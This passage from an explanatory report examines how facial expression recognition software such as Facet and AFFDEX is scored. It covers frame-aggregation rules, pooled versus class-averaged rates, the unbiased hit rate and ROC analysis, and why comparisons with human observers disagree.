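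The explanation doesn't help software much, because a camera can't detect a hidden emotion any more than one that never reached the face. It also doesn't cover every case, since the people in DynEmo were alone and infants haven't learned any rules. But being alone may not remove social influence completely. Tcherkassof and Dupré cite an experiment in which people's expressions changed depending on whether they believed a friend was doing the same task in another room.

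In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) examined whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations, such as weddings and sports competitions. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 YouTube clips of one to three seconds with emotion words, including awe, triumph, doubt and pain. The team then trained a neural network on these labels to recognise 16 expressions.

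A second network classified each of three million videos from 144 countries into one of 653 situations. The researchers then checked which expressions occurred with which situations in each of 12 world regions, and found similar patterns across regions. For instance, "amusement" faces occurred with practical jokes and "pain" faces with weight lifting.

The result would be circular if the second network had used the faces themselves to classify the situation. To check, the team took another three million videos and identified the situation only from their written titles and descriptions. The associations were slightly weaker but similar.

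The study is strong evidence that facial expressions have some regular connection with what is happening to a person. It covers far more people, places and kinds of expression than the laboratory studies do, and it uses what people do in front of ordinary cameras.

Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the use of video and context but objected to the labels. All the raters came from one country, and they chose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of describing the movement with words such as "scowl". The network may therefore have learned what these raters believe about faces. The team also collected only 273,599 ratings, about three for every two clips, so most clips can't have had more than a couple. The FER+ team wanted ten for a stable label.

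Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper for the journal, said that it doesn't allow anyone to read emotions or intentions from a face. Cowen agreed, telling the magazine that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements", and that the same expression at a sports event might go with a better or worse feeling in one culture than in another. In Dawel and colleagues' terms, the study links situations to how faces look to raters, without measuring what the people shown felt.

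For a follow-up, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotional videos from viewers mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked them what they had felt. They found 21 distinct dimensions of emotion in the reports, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Many movements differed in strength between Japan and the other regions but accompanied similar experiences. This answers the objection that the earlier study had no evidence about feelings, and it is probably the best case for a real link between facial expressions and feelings.

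The same researchers describe the individual differences in experience as "massive". Each video drew about 21 reactions on average. A pattern that is clear across thousands of reactions can still predict one viewer's experience poorly, as with the correlation of 0.30. The results therefore support Witkower and colleagues' view of the link, but give a buyer little reason to trust a label on a single face.

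Developers have a reason to look beyond six emotions. *More than just smiling* (2026) examined 22 positive emotions and identified 13 facial patterns, each linked to one or two emotions. Some had little to do with smiling. Interest was associated with horizontal head movement, and gratitude and relief shared raised eyebrows and a raised chin. The researchers found no specific facial behaviour for five of the emotions, including admiration, so adding those labels wouldn't help software that analyses only the face.

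## How a true positive rate is computed and what it leaves out

Facet's score of 61.9% in the eight-product test comes from two calculations. The first reduces the software's frame-by-frame scores for each clip, about 600 numbers for a four-second clip, to a single emotion label. The second converts the 937 labels into a percentage. Researchers have to choose a method for each calculation, and their choices affect the score.

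### From frame scores to one answer

Dupré and colleagues summed each emotion's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), over all frames and chose the emotion with the largest total. A simpler rule, which can give a different result, is to average each emotion's probability over the frames and choose the highest average.

Suppose a four-second clip has 100 frames. In 98 of them, the software gives happiness a probability of 0.6 and surprise almost zero. In the other two, it gives surprise 0.99 and happiness almost zero. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1.

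| Rule | Happiness | Surprise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.59 | 0.02 | Happiness |
| Add up the odds | 147 | 198 | Surprise |

Under the odds rule, two frames of surprise (80 milliseconds) outweigh nearly four seconds of happiness. This can help in a clip that begins and ends with a neutral face, because the peak of the expression may last only a few frames, but it hurts if the surprise reading is an error, for instance because the person blinked.

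The argument for using odds is that Facet's output already expresses them. For each frame and emotion, Facet returns an evidence score, the base-10 logarithm of the odds that an expert coder would see that emotion. A score of 0 means even odds, 1 means ten to one, and 2 means a hundred to one. An earlier team had averaged these scores. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* does not, because the averages might no longer reflect the odds.

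Their argument doesn't show which rule is more accurate. Averaging the evidence scores is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which one extreme frame in a hundred hardly changes. Whether that is an advantage depends on how often extreme frames show a real expression. Researchers could compare the rules by running both on the same clips.

*Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (Eing, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares two other rules. Its system divides a video into overlapping stretches of about three seconds. Under one rule, each stretch counts as one vote for an emotion, and under the other, the system adds up the probabilities from all the stretches. On two collections of acted videos, the scores under the two rules differed by less than one percentage point.

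Neither of those rules lets a brief extreme outweigh the rest of the video, as adding odds can. The actors also speak one set sentence per video, so the expression probably stays the same for most of it. The choice of rule probably matters more for longer recordings like those in DynEmo, which average 99 seconds.

Some newer systems process several frames together and return one label, so they don't need a rule for combining frames. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, tested two vision–language models, which answer written questions about images and video. They gave each model 16 equally spaced frames per clip. This works for short clips, but 16 frames from a typical DynEmo recording would be about six seconds apart, and a brief smile could fall between two of them.

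### The counts behind the rates

For any one emotion, say happiness, each of a classifier's answers falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a happy clip that the classifier labels happy, and a false negative (FN) is a happy clip that it labels as something else. A false positive (FP) is a clip of another emotion that it labels happy, and a true negative (TN) is a clip of another emotion that it doesn't label happy.

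| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of happy clips that the software labels as happy |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of other clips that the software labels as happy |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of "happy" answers that are correct |
| Pooled rate | Sum of TP over all emotions / number of clips | Share of all clips that the software labels correctly |
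| Class-averaged rate | Sum of the true positive rates / number of emotions | Average true positive rate, with every emotion counting equally |

In the benchmark of four happy clips and six disgusted ones, the software finds three of the happy clips, so its true positive rate for happiness is 75%. If it never labels a disgusted clip as happy, its false positive rate is 0% and its precision is 100%. If it labels all six disgusted clips as happy, its false positive rate is 100% and its precision is 33%, since only three of its nine "happy" answers are correct.

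The pooled rate is also an average of the true positive rates, but it weights each emotion by its share of the clips. Computer vision researchers therefore call it weighted average recall, and the class-averaged rate unweighted average recall. Under the formulas in *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026), weighted average recall equals the share of all clips that the software classifies correctly.

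Pooled and class-averaged true positive rates can differ a lot. Pandey and colleagues trained a model called Qwen3-VL on DFEW, a collection of in-the-wild videos with seven labels, and tested it on 11,697 of the videos. Its pooled rate was 75.4% and its class-averaged rate was 65.7%.

The pooled rate is often higher because the common emotions tend to be the easy ones. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) compares models on several datasets of face images and reports that they did best on neutral and happy faces, which were also the most frequent. The models got 86% of happy faces right but only 29% of disgusted ones. Disgusted faces were about a twentieth as common as happy ones, so the low rate on them has little effect on the pooled rate.

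Georgiou and colleagues also list the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, as a common measure. They write that researchers working with uneven data prefer its macro version, which gives each emotion's F1 score equal weight in the average.

### What the 2020 headline rates count

The headline figures in the eight-product test are pooled rates, which we can check from the published margins of error. For a share *r* of *n* independent clips, the usual 95% interval is *r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). For Facet, *r* = 0.619 and *n* = 937 give a margin of 3.11 percentage points, which matches the published interval of 58.79% to 65.01%. A class-averaged rate would need a different formula.

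The calculation treats every clip as a separate trial, but 78 people supplied almost all the posed clips in sets of six. If the software has trouble with someone's face in one clip, it will probably have trouble in the others too, so the margin of error is likely to be somewhat too small.

The problem is worse for the average of the eight products, 53.9%, where the published margin of 1.13 points is what 8 × 937 = 7,496 independent trials would give. The products' answers to the same clip aren't independent, because a clip that is hard for one product is often hard for the rest. The margins also don't account for the choice of databases. Facet's rate ranged from 26% to 97% across the 14 databases it was later run on, so a buyer can expect much larger differences on new material than the three points suggest.

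### Chance depends on the mix of clips

All eight products beat random guessing, which gives 16.7% with six labels. A program that ignores the face and guesses based on which emotions are common can score much higher than that, so it is also a reasonable baseline.

| Program | BU-4DFE (posed) | UT-Dallas (spontaneous) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of six labels at random | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Guesses each label as often as it occurs | 16.7% | 29.2% |
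| Always answers "happiness" | 16.7% | 41.7% |

The three programs score the same on BU-4DFE because it has almost equal numbers of clips for each emotion. Facet probably got about 56% of the UT-Dallas clips right. That is 39 percentage points above random guessing but only 14 above a program that doesn't analyze the face.

A program that always answered "happiness" would be right on 29.2% of the 937 clips. The lowest-scoring of the eight products reached 48.4%, so all of them used information from the face. Averaging the true positive rates of the six emotions removes the advantage of always answering "happiness", because a program that always gives the same answer gets 100% for one emotion and 0% for the other five, an average of 16.7% on either database.

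In *On measuring performance in category judgment studies of nonverbal behavior*, Wagner (1993) reviewed studies published between 1979 and 1991 that reported results separately for different emotions or other categories. Almost all of them used an unsuitable measure of accuracy, compared accuracy with the wrong chance level, or misapplied a statistical test.

A true positive rate also depends on how many labels there are to choose from. *Introducing the Geneva Multimodal Expression Corpus for experimental research on emotion perception* (Bänziger, Mortillaro and Scherer, 2011) reports results for GEMEP, one of the acted databases on which Facet later did badly. It includes an index that Rosenthal and Rubin developed to compare tests with different numbers of options. The index converts a rate *P* on a test with *k* labels into the equivalent rate for two labels, using the formula *P*(*k*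 − 1) / (1 + *P*(*k* − 2)). Random guessing scores 0.5 on this index however many labels there are.

In results from Pandey and colleagues, Qwen3-VL, with no training on either collection, had a class-averaged true positive rate of 52.2% on DFEW, which has seven labels, and 37.9% on MAFW, a similar collection with eleven. The index is nearly the same for both, at 0.87 and 0.86, so most of the 14-point gap could come from the longer list of labels. However, the conversion treats all wrong labels as equally likely, and classifiers confuse anger with disgust much more often than with happiness.

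### Three anger clips

The class-averaged rate keeps common emotions from dominating the result, but it gives equal weight to rare emotions whose rates are based on only a few clips. The eight-product test included only three anger clips from UT-Dallas, so a product's true positive rate for spontaneous anger could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

If a product labelled two of the three clips correctly, the Wilson interval, a margin of error for a share that also works with small samples, would run from 21% to 94%. For a product that labelled 52 of the 78 posed anger clips correctly, the same share, it would run from 56% to 76%.

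In a class-averaged rate for the spontaneous clips, one anger clip counts for 5.6 percentage points, as much as 65 happiness clips, so one lucky answer on an anger clip could change how the products rank. In the pooled rate, each clip counts for 0.2 points, but happiness clips make up 42% of the total and anger clips less than 1%. No weighting can make up for having so few anger clips. It would be better to report each emotion separately, with its number of clips, and to give no rate for anger.

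### AFFDEX on 250 balanced clips

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing equal numbers of clips for each emotion. Bian, Kim and Krumhuber (2026), in *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions*, did this with five databases of spontaneous expressions: BINED, BP4D, DISFA, EB+ and Emognition. They had planned to cover all six basic emotions but dropped anger because the databases didn't contain enough of it.

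For each of the other five emotions, they randomly picked ten clips from each database, five of men and five of women, for 50 clips per emotion and 250 in all. No person appeared twice for the same emotion in the same database. The clips lasted from five seconds to a little over two minutes.

Bian and colleagues ran the clips through a version of AFFDEX that iMotions distributes. AFFDEX is in the same product family as the classifier that came sixth in the 2020 test. It gives each emotion a score from 0 to 100 in each frame. The researchers averaged each emotion's scores over the clip and took the emotion with the highest average, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from the odds rule.

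AFFDEX labelled 86 of the 250 clips (34.4%) correctly. The table gives the results for each emotion. Its second and third columns show the whole numbers of clips that correspond to the published rates.

| Emotion (50 clips each) | Times AFFDEX gave this label | Correct | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 132 | 47 | 94% | 42.5% | 35.6% |
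| Disgust | 41 | 12 | 24% | 14.5% | 29.3% |
| Surprise | 33 | 12 | 24% | 10.5% | 36.4% |
| Fear | 22 | 8 | 16% | 7.0% | 36.4% |
| Sadness | 10 | 7 | 14% | 1.5% | 70.0% |

AFFDEX labelled more than half of the clips as happy, including 85 of the 200 that carried another label. Nearly two out of three of its "happy" answers were wrong. On true positive rates alone, it still looks excellent at recognising happiness and poor at everything else. A program that labelled the same share of clips as happy at random would have had a true positive rate of 53% for happiness.

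The opposite happened with sadness. AFFDEX missed 43 of the 50 sad clips, but seven of its ten "sad" answers were correct. That 70% precision is the highest in the table, though it is based on only ten answers and its Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. The software would miss most sad viewers, but it might be useful to someone who needs a few reliable examples of sadness.

The labels in the table add up to 238, so AFFDEX must have given the other 12 clips a label that wasn't among the five. That label was probably anger, which the software could return even though no clip was labeled with it. Bian and colleagues compare the 34.4% with a chance level of 20%, based on five emotions, but random guessing among six labels would get 16.7% of these clips right.

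### Why so many faces counted as happy

AFFDEX also measures 19 facial movements, so Bian and colleagues could use regression to estimate how much each one contributed to each emotion score. AU12 (raising the lip corners) accounted for 74% of the total weight for happiness. A one-standard-deviation increase in AU12 raised the happiness score by about 24 points, compared with about 3 for AU6 (raising the cheeks). The 19 movements together explained 92% of the variation in the happiness score.

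The software therefore treats almost any smile as happiness. It classified 29 clips labelled fear as happy, along with 27 labelled disgust and 22 labelled surprise. Some of these answers, like Facet's similar errors, may have described the face accurately but still counted as false positives.

Other emotions also depended heavily on one movement. AU9, the wrinkled nose, had 62% of the weight for disgust, and AU5, the raised upper eyelid, had 61% for fear. Such software will do well when a face makes that movement and badly when it expresses the emotion another way.

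Bian and colleagues found that clips closer to the textbook pattern were easier to classify. An increase of one standard deviation in prototypicality went with a 26% rise in accuracy. Accuracy rose by only 7% with complexity, meaning stronger and more varied facial activity, and fell by 13% with ambiguity, meaning signs of several emotions at once. On average, prototypical patterns made up only about 9% of the measured facial activity.

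According to Bian and colleagues, Affectiva trained and validated AFFDEX on a large collection of spontaneous expressions, recorded while people watched emotional videos. Judging by its weights, AFFDEX still seems to combine facial movements into emotions according to the textbook patterns.

### Averages over databases and over men and women

A pooled rate can also hide differences between groups of clips. AFFDEX's rates for the five databases ranged from 30% for DISFA to 42% for Emognition. The differences weren't statistically significant, but with only 50 clips per database, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. However, AFFDEX recognised fear significantly better in Emognition than in three of the other databases, and surprise better in BINED than in three of the others.

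The difference between men and women was clearer. AFFDEX correctly labelled 50 of the 125 men's clips (40.0%) and 36 of the 125 women's clips (28.8%). Bian and colleagues call this a gender bias in the software.

Disgust accounts for more than half of the gap between men and women. AFFDEX recognised disgust in 10 of 25 men and 2 of 25 women. Without the disgust clips, the rates would be 40% for men and 34% for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this size. The researchers' test found no significant evidence that the gap varied by emotion, so disgust's large share of it could also be partly due to chance.

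The experiment also can't show whether the gap came from the software or from differences in expression. If women smiled more than men during the disgusting films, AFFDEX would have labelled more of them as happy even if it measured every movement equally well. Comparing its output with facial movements recorded by trained human coders would separate the two explanations. In either case, the overall rate of 34.4% describes neither group well.

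### The same classifier with a different mix

Bian and colleagues used equal numbers of clips for each emotion, so their pooled and class-averaged rates are the same. We can calculate what AFFDEX would have scored if the emotions had occurred in the same proportions as in the UT-Dallas clips of the 2020 test, excluding the three anger clips.

| Emotion | AFFDEX's true positive rate | Share of clips, balanced set | Share of clips, UT-Dallas mix |
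|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 94% | 20% | 42.0% |
| Disgust | 24% | 20% | 25.5% |
| Surprise | 24% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Sadness | 14% | 20% | 8.1% |
| Fear | 16% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Pooled rate | | 34.4% | 52.3% |

AFFDEX's score rises by 18 points, from 34.4% on the balanced clips to 52.3% on the UT-Dallas mix, with no improvement in the software. This is more than the gap between the best and worst products in the 2020 test, which was under 14 points. But AFFDEX's lead over always answering "happiness" shrinks from 14 points on the balanced clips, where that strategy scores 20%, to 10 points on the UT-Dallas mix, where it scores 42.0%.

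The mix of emotions can change which product scores higher. A competitor that recognised every emotion half of the time would beat AFFDEX by almost 16 points on the balanced clips but lose to it by two points on the UT-Dallas mix.

Precision also changes with the mix of emotions. If AFFDEX mislabelled each other emotion as happiness as often as it did in this study, its precision for happiness would rise from 36% to about 60% because more of the clips would show happiness. The true positive rate for a single emotion doesn't depend on the mix in this way, which is a good reason to publish it separately for each emotion.

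These calculations assume that AFFDEX would recognise each emotion equally well in both sets of clips. It would probably do better on UT-Dallas, which was the easiest of the spontaneous databases for Facet. The 52.3% therefore illustrates how the mix of emotions affects a score and is not a prediction.

### The unbiased hit rate

A classifier can have a high true positive rate because it uses a label too often, or high precision because it uses the label very rarely. Wagner proposed the unbiased hit rate, which is the true positive rate multiplied by the precision, or TP² / ((TP + FN) × (TP + FP)). It reaches 1 only if the classifier finds every clip of an emotion and never gives that label to another clip.

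For AFFDEX and happiness, it is 0.94 × 0.356, or 0.33. The table gives this value for all five emotions, next to the value expected from a program that used each label as often as AFFDEX did but assigned the labels at random.

| Emotion | True positive rate | Unbiased hit rate | Expected from random use of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Sadness | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
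| Surprise | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Disgust | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Fear | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Happiness still has the highest unbiased hit rate, but its lead is much smaller than its true positive rate suggests. Sadness moves from last place to second. The numbers are low partly because the measure multiplies two fractions, the true positive rate and precision. A classifier with 50% on both gets only 0.25, so an unbiased hit rate isn't comparable to an ordinary percentage of correct answers.

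The unbiased hit rate can also differ between emotions that have similar true positive rates. Bänziger and colleagues had 19 people watch the GEMEP clips without sound and choose among 17 emotions and neutral. They identified surprise 44% of the time and fear 46% of the time. But they chose surprise 169 times, though only 95 of the clips they saw showed it, and fear 131 times, though 190 did. The unbiased hit rate was 0.13 for surprise and 0.34 for fear. Much of their apparent skill at recognising surprise came from choosing that label often.

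Bänziger and colleagues nevertheless criticise the unbiased hit rate. A low value can result from judges missing the emotion or overusing its label, and readers can't tell which from the value alone. The measure also counts only the intended emotion as correct, which the researchers consider too strict for acted scenes that don't follow standard patterns. In their test, viewers labelled 18% of the hot anger clips as irritation, and this answer lowers the unbiased hit rate as much as "joy" would.

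The unbiased hit rate doesn't remove the effect of the mix of emotions either, because precision depends on that mix. A program that always answers "happiness" would get 0.42 for happiness on the UT-Dallas clips, more than AFFDEX got on the balanced ones. It would score zero on the other emotions, so the problem is easy to spot unless a developer publishes only one of the values.

Bänziger and colleagues recommend publishing the full confusion matrix, a table of how often judges gave each label to each emotion. If the table contains counts, readers can calculate all the measures in this section from it, including the score on a different mix of emotions. Dupré and colleagues provided confusion matrices for the eight products in a supplementary figure, separately for posed and spontaneous clips.

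### Excluded clips and near misses

A confusion matrix covers only the clips that the researchers scored. DFEW has 16,372 clips, each labeled by ten annotators, but the benchmark uses only the 12,059 for which at least six annotators chose the same label. The score excludes the remaining quarter, on which annotators agreed least.

Those videos would probably be hard for software too. The version of Qwen3-VL that Pandey and colleagues trained on DFEW had a class-averaged rate of 82.4% on videos where all ten annotators agreed, and 51.8% where only six did. A user can't leave out ambiguous faces this way, because nobody has voted on them beforehand.

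When software returns no answer for a video, researchers can either drop the video or count it as an error. Pandey and colleagues counted such videos as errors. Their trained model gave no usable answer for 31 of the 11,697 videos, so the choice changed the result by only about 0.2 points. The choice would matter much more for software that often fails to find the face.

These rates also give no credit for a wrong answer that some annotators chose. On all the test videos, the model trained by Pandey and colleagues chose the majority label in 75.4% of cases, another label that at least one annotator had chosen in 15.7%, and some other label or none in 8.9%.

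Some of the model's wrong answers would match an annotator's vote anyway, because software and people tend to confuse the same pairs of emotions. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers 5,000 times among videos with the same majority label and the same number of votes for it. In videos where the annotators disagreed, 69% of the actual errors matched at least one annotator's vote, compared with an average of 41% after shuffling. The model was therefore responding to something in the particular video that some of the annotators had also seen.

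One vote out of ten is weak support for a model's answer, since a single annotator may have been careless. When Pandey and colleagues required at least two votes for the model's answer, the share of errors with that support fell to about 44%. They recommend that benchmarks keep the individual votes and report this share alongside accuracy.

Researchers could do the same for the commercial products in the 2020 test, because 14 people labelled every clip. If the released data include each observer's answers, researchers could count how many of Facet's 357 errors matched what some of the observers saw.

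## Why comparisons with human observers disagree

The 14 people in the eight-product test matched the database's label 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the average product. Other researchers have found that software did as well as people or better. Better software can't explain much of the disagreement, because several of the tests used Facet or its predecessor, CERT. The comparisons differ mainly in which clips the researchers chose and how they scored the people.

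### Five tests with different winners

*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports a test of Facet on 3,812 clips and a smaller study with human observers. For the smaller study, the researchers picked two clips at random for each emotion from each database. Two databases lacked some of the emotions, which left 162 clips, 108 posed and 54 spontaneous. They cut recordings longer than 15 seconds down to the part that showed the expression. Each of 124 observers watched 81 clips and divided 100% of their confidence among eight options: the six basic emotions, "other emotion" and "neutral". The observers were right 65.1% of the time, and Facet was right on 106 of the 162 clips (65.4%).

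*Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions*, a 2021 paper by Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues in the journal *Emotion*, also used clips from a wide range of databases. The software beat human observers on posed clips with prototypical facial patterns and matched them on spontaneous clips. People and software both did better on posed clips.

*Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions* (2023) compares Facet with people on still images. Its 162 source clips appear to be the same ones as in the 14-database study. For each of six emotions, the researchers took the frame from each clip that Facet scored highest for that emotion, which gave 972 images. Each of 154 people saw one image from each clip for 15 seconds and rated how clearly it expressed each emotion. Facet's odds of being right were about 1.65 times as high as people's, so if people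 were right 50% of the time, Facet would be right about 62% of the time.

Yitzhak, Giladi and colleagues (2017), in *Gently does it*, got a very different result. They made clips in which people conveyed emotions subtly, without having to use prototypical expressions. According to the figures that Dupré and colleagues cite, observers recognised far more of these clips than CERT did, but the two were almost level on clips of prototypical expressions.

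| Test | Material | Observers | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupré and colleagues | 937 posed and spontaneous clips | 72.5% | 53.9% (average of eight), 61.9% (Facet) |
| *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* | 162 posed and spontaneous clips | 65.1% | 65.4% (Facet) |
| Krumhuber and colleagues | Posed clips | Behind | Ahead |
| Krumhuber and colleagues | Spontaneous clips | Level | Level |
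| *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions* | 972 still images | Behind | Ahead (Facet) |
| Yitzhak and colleagues | Prototypical clips | 88% | 89% (CERT) |
| Yitzhak and colleagues | Subtle clips | 79% | 21% (CERT) |

### Which product and which clips

In the eight-product test, people beat the average product by 18.6 points but Facet by only 10.6. Most of the other tests compared people with a single product, often Facet, which scored highest of the eight. The average describes the market in 2020, but a buyer needs the figure for the product they are considering.

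The best product also depends on the pictures. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* compares three products with 101 people. On posed laboratory photographs, FaceReader was right 97% of the time and was more accurate than the people, who were more accurate than Microsoft's Azure and Face++. On stills from films, Azure was right 57% of the time, about level with people, while FaceReader and Face++ were much less accurate, at under a third. These percentages exclude images for which a product gave no usable result, including 20% of the film stills for Azure and 74% for FaceReader. Counting those as errors lowers Azure's accuracy on the film stills to about 45%.

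The small sample in the 14-database study may have favored Facet. Based on Facet's scores on the complete databases, we would expect it to score about 57% on a sample with this mix of databases, eight points below its actual score. Some of the difference may come from giving each emotion equal weight and from trimming the long recordings, which removed minutes when little happened. Some may be luck, since a score based on 162 clips has a margin of error of about seven points. The observers judged only the sample, so we don't know how they would have scored on the complete databases, but their exact tie with Facet on 162 clips is compatible with either side leading by several points.

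The clips also differ in how closely they match the textbook patterns. Trained coders examined the clips used by Yitzhak and colleagues and found that the subtle ones lacked many of the key movements of prototypical expressions. CERT therefore had little to detect, while people evidently used other information. The still-image results fit this explanation, since prototypicality predicted Facet's accuracy more strongly than people's, while the total number of facial movements that seemed to be present predicted people's accuracy more strongly than Facet's. A test made up mostly of prototypical poses will tend to show software matching or outperforming people.

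Krumhuber and colleagues found that people and software did equally well on spontaneous clips, although people might be expected to do better because the expressions are less prototypical. People do worse on spontaneous clips than on posed ones, so software can match them there and still not be very useful.

Published ranges are a poor way to compare people with software. Kim and colleagues write that people typically recognise 15% to 65% of spontaneous expressions and software 50% to 70%. The range for software is higher, but the two ranges come from different clips and different lists of emotions. On the spontaneous clips in the 14 databases, Facet scored 44.5%, below the bottom of the range for software.

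People's accuracy also depends on which emotions are tested. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, ten psychology students sorted videos of faces into five categories, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right on 19% of the fear videos and 17% of the sexual desire videos. A machine-learning classifier did better than chance on both, and about as well as the students on neutral faces, disgust and amusement. But on the film stills, people recognised fear better than all three products.

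Comparisons that use still images probably favour software. The odds that Facet was right were about six times as high on the frames where its score for the labelled emotion peaked as on the complete clips. In a second experiment, 303 people did about as well on the clips as on those frames, though they had already seen one still from each clip, which may have helped them. Someone using the software on unlabelled video could not choose frames this way, because it requires knowing the right emotion.

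The source of the labels may explain part of the human observers' lead over the software in the eight-product test. The people who labeled the UT-Dallas clips and the 14 observers both judged them by eye, and they probably share habits of interpretation that software trained on other material lacks. Observers don't have this advantage on the posed clips, where the label is the expression the psychologist requested.

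### One judge or a vote

A group of people usually recognises more expressions than its average member, because the members make different mistakes. If three observers were each right on 72.5% of clips and made their mistakes independently, at least two would be right on 81%. Real observers find the same clips hard, so the gain would be smaller.

Dupré and colleagues say they used the label that most observers chose for each clip. However, their published interval for the observers, 72.5% plus or minus 0.76 points, matches the one we get by treating all 13,118 individual answers (14 people times 937 clips) as separate trials. With 937 group answers, the margin would be about 2.9 points. The 72.5% therefore seems to be the accuracy of a typical single person. A vote among the 14 would probably have scored higher, which would have increased the observers' lead.

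*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) shows how much this choice can matter. The test had 36 photographs of the area around the eyes, each with four words to choose from. A sample of 17,680 people averaged 71%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, averaged 90% over 100 runs and outscored even people near the top of the human range.

The researchers then formed random groups of 5 to 90 people and took each group's most common answer. They estimated that these groups were right 99.8% of the time, while groups of GPT-4o runs were right 95.9% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting can't remove them. On a second test with more diverse faces, people again scored lower than GPT-4o individually (62% against 83%) but higher in groups (96% against 92%). The individual and group results used the same people and pictures and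 differed only in scoring. This type of test shows only the eyes and offers four options, so the size of the effect may not carry over to video clips.

*Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions* describes a group score that is stricter than an ordinary vote. About 26 people saw each image, and the group counted as right only if more than half of them recognised the labelled emotion. For Facet, the researchers took the emotion with the highest score as its answer. Suppose 45% of observers saw fear in a fearful face, 35% saw surprise and 20% saw sadness. The group would count as wrong even though fear was the most common answer, while Facet would count as right if its scores were split the same way.

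This rule probably explains some of Facet's lead, especially on ambiguous faces. The researchers' choice of frames also helped Facet, but only on one image in six, the frame in which its score for the labelled emotion peaked. The other five were frames in which its score for a wrong emotion peaked, which should have made them harder for Facet. It still beat the observers on those five, but by a smaller margin.

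For the posed photographs and film stills, the researchers also averaged the ratings of small groups of people. Each person rated about 116 of the 2,633 images, so an image had between four and five raters on average. When FaceReader beat people on the posed photographs, it therefore beat a group average, which is harder than beating individuals.

### Answers that only people could give

Human observers in the eight-product test could lose points by answering "no/other emotion", an answer the software couldn't give. Observers in the 14-database study had two such options, "other emotion" and "neutral".

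Suppose the observers in the 14-database study chose one of the two extra options on 12% of trials. Their score would have been two points higher if they had instead guessed at random among the six emotions on those trials, and about nine points higher if they had done as well on them as on the rest. The true effect is unknown and may be small, but it is probably larger for faint expressions. People called the film stills neutral much more often than they did the posed photographs, although most of the stills were labeled with an emotion.

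People scored 7.4 points lower in the 14-database study than in the eight-product test, while Facet scored 3.5 points higher. People's lower score therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the change from a clear human lead to a tie. The extra option may have contributed, along with the harder databases and the drop in the share of happy clips from 29% to 17%. But the extra option can't fully explain why software did well, since the observers who judged the still images had no "other" or "neutral" option and still came second.

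Software has an advantage over people when a benchmark includes neutral faces. *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral* reports that software recognised 90% of 100 neutral photographs and people 59%. One suggested reason is that people see emotions in faces that show none. All three products tested on the posed photographs also recognised the neutral ones better than people did. A benchmark limited to the six basic emotions doesn't measure this advantage.

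### What the ROC analysis measured

Dupré and colleagues also compared people and software using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An ordinary ROC curve shows how well a score detects something, such as happiness. Each point on the curve gives the true and false positive rates when every clip that scores above a certain threshold is counted as happy. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen happy clip has a higher happiness score than a randomly chosen clip of another emotion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

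The comparison of people and three products on photographs and film stills closely follows this form. Each image counts as seven observations, one for each of six emotions and one for neutral. The area is large if the scores for correct labels tend to be higher than the scores for wrong ones.

The eight-product test used only the software's confidence in its answer, which is the largest share under the odds rule, and whether that answer was right. Its "true positive rate" is the share of right answers with confidence above the threshold, and its "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is then the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures how well confidence predicts whether an answer is right, so a product that was right on only 30% of clips could have an area of 1 if its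 confidence was higher on all of those clips than on any of the others.

For people, "confidence" was the share of the 14 observers who chose the most common label. If 13 chose happiness, the confidence was 0.93, however sure each of them felt. The area for people was close to 1, far above that of any product, which means the observers usually matched the database's label when they agreed with one another and often didn't when they were split. Agreement among 14 people is different evidence from one program's certainty, and a closer equivalent for software would be the share of the eight products that gave the same label.

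Four of the products had a larger area on spontaneous clips than on posed ones, although most products got fewer of the spontaneous clips right. An invented example with eight clips of each kind shows how both can be true.

| Clips | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Share right | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posed | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.88, 0.75 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Spontaneous | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 50% | 0.94 |

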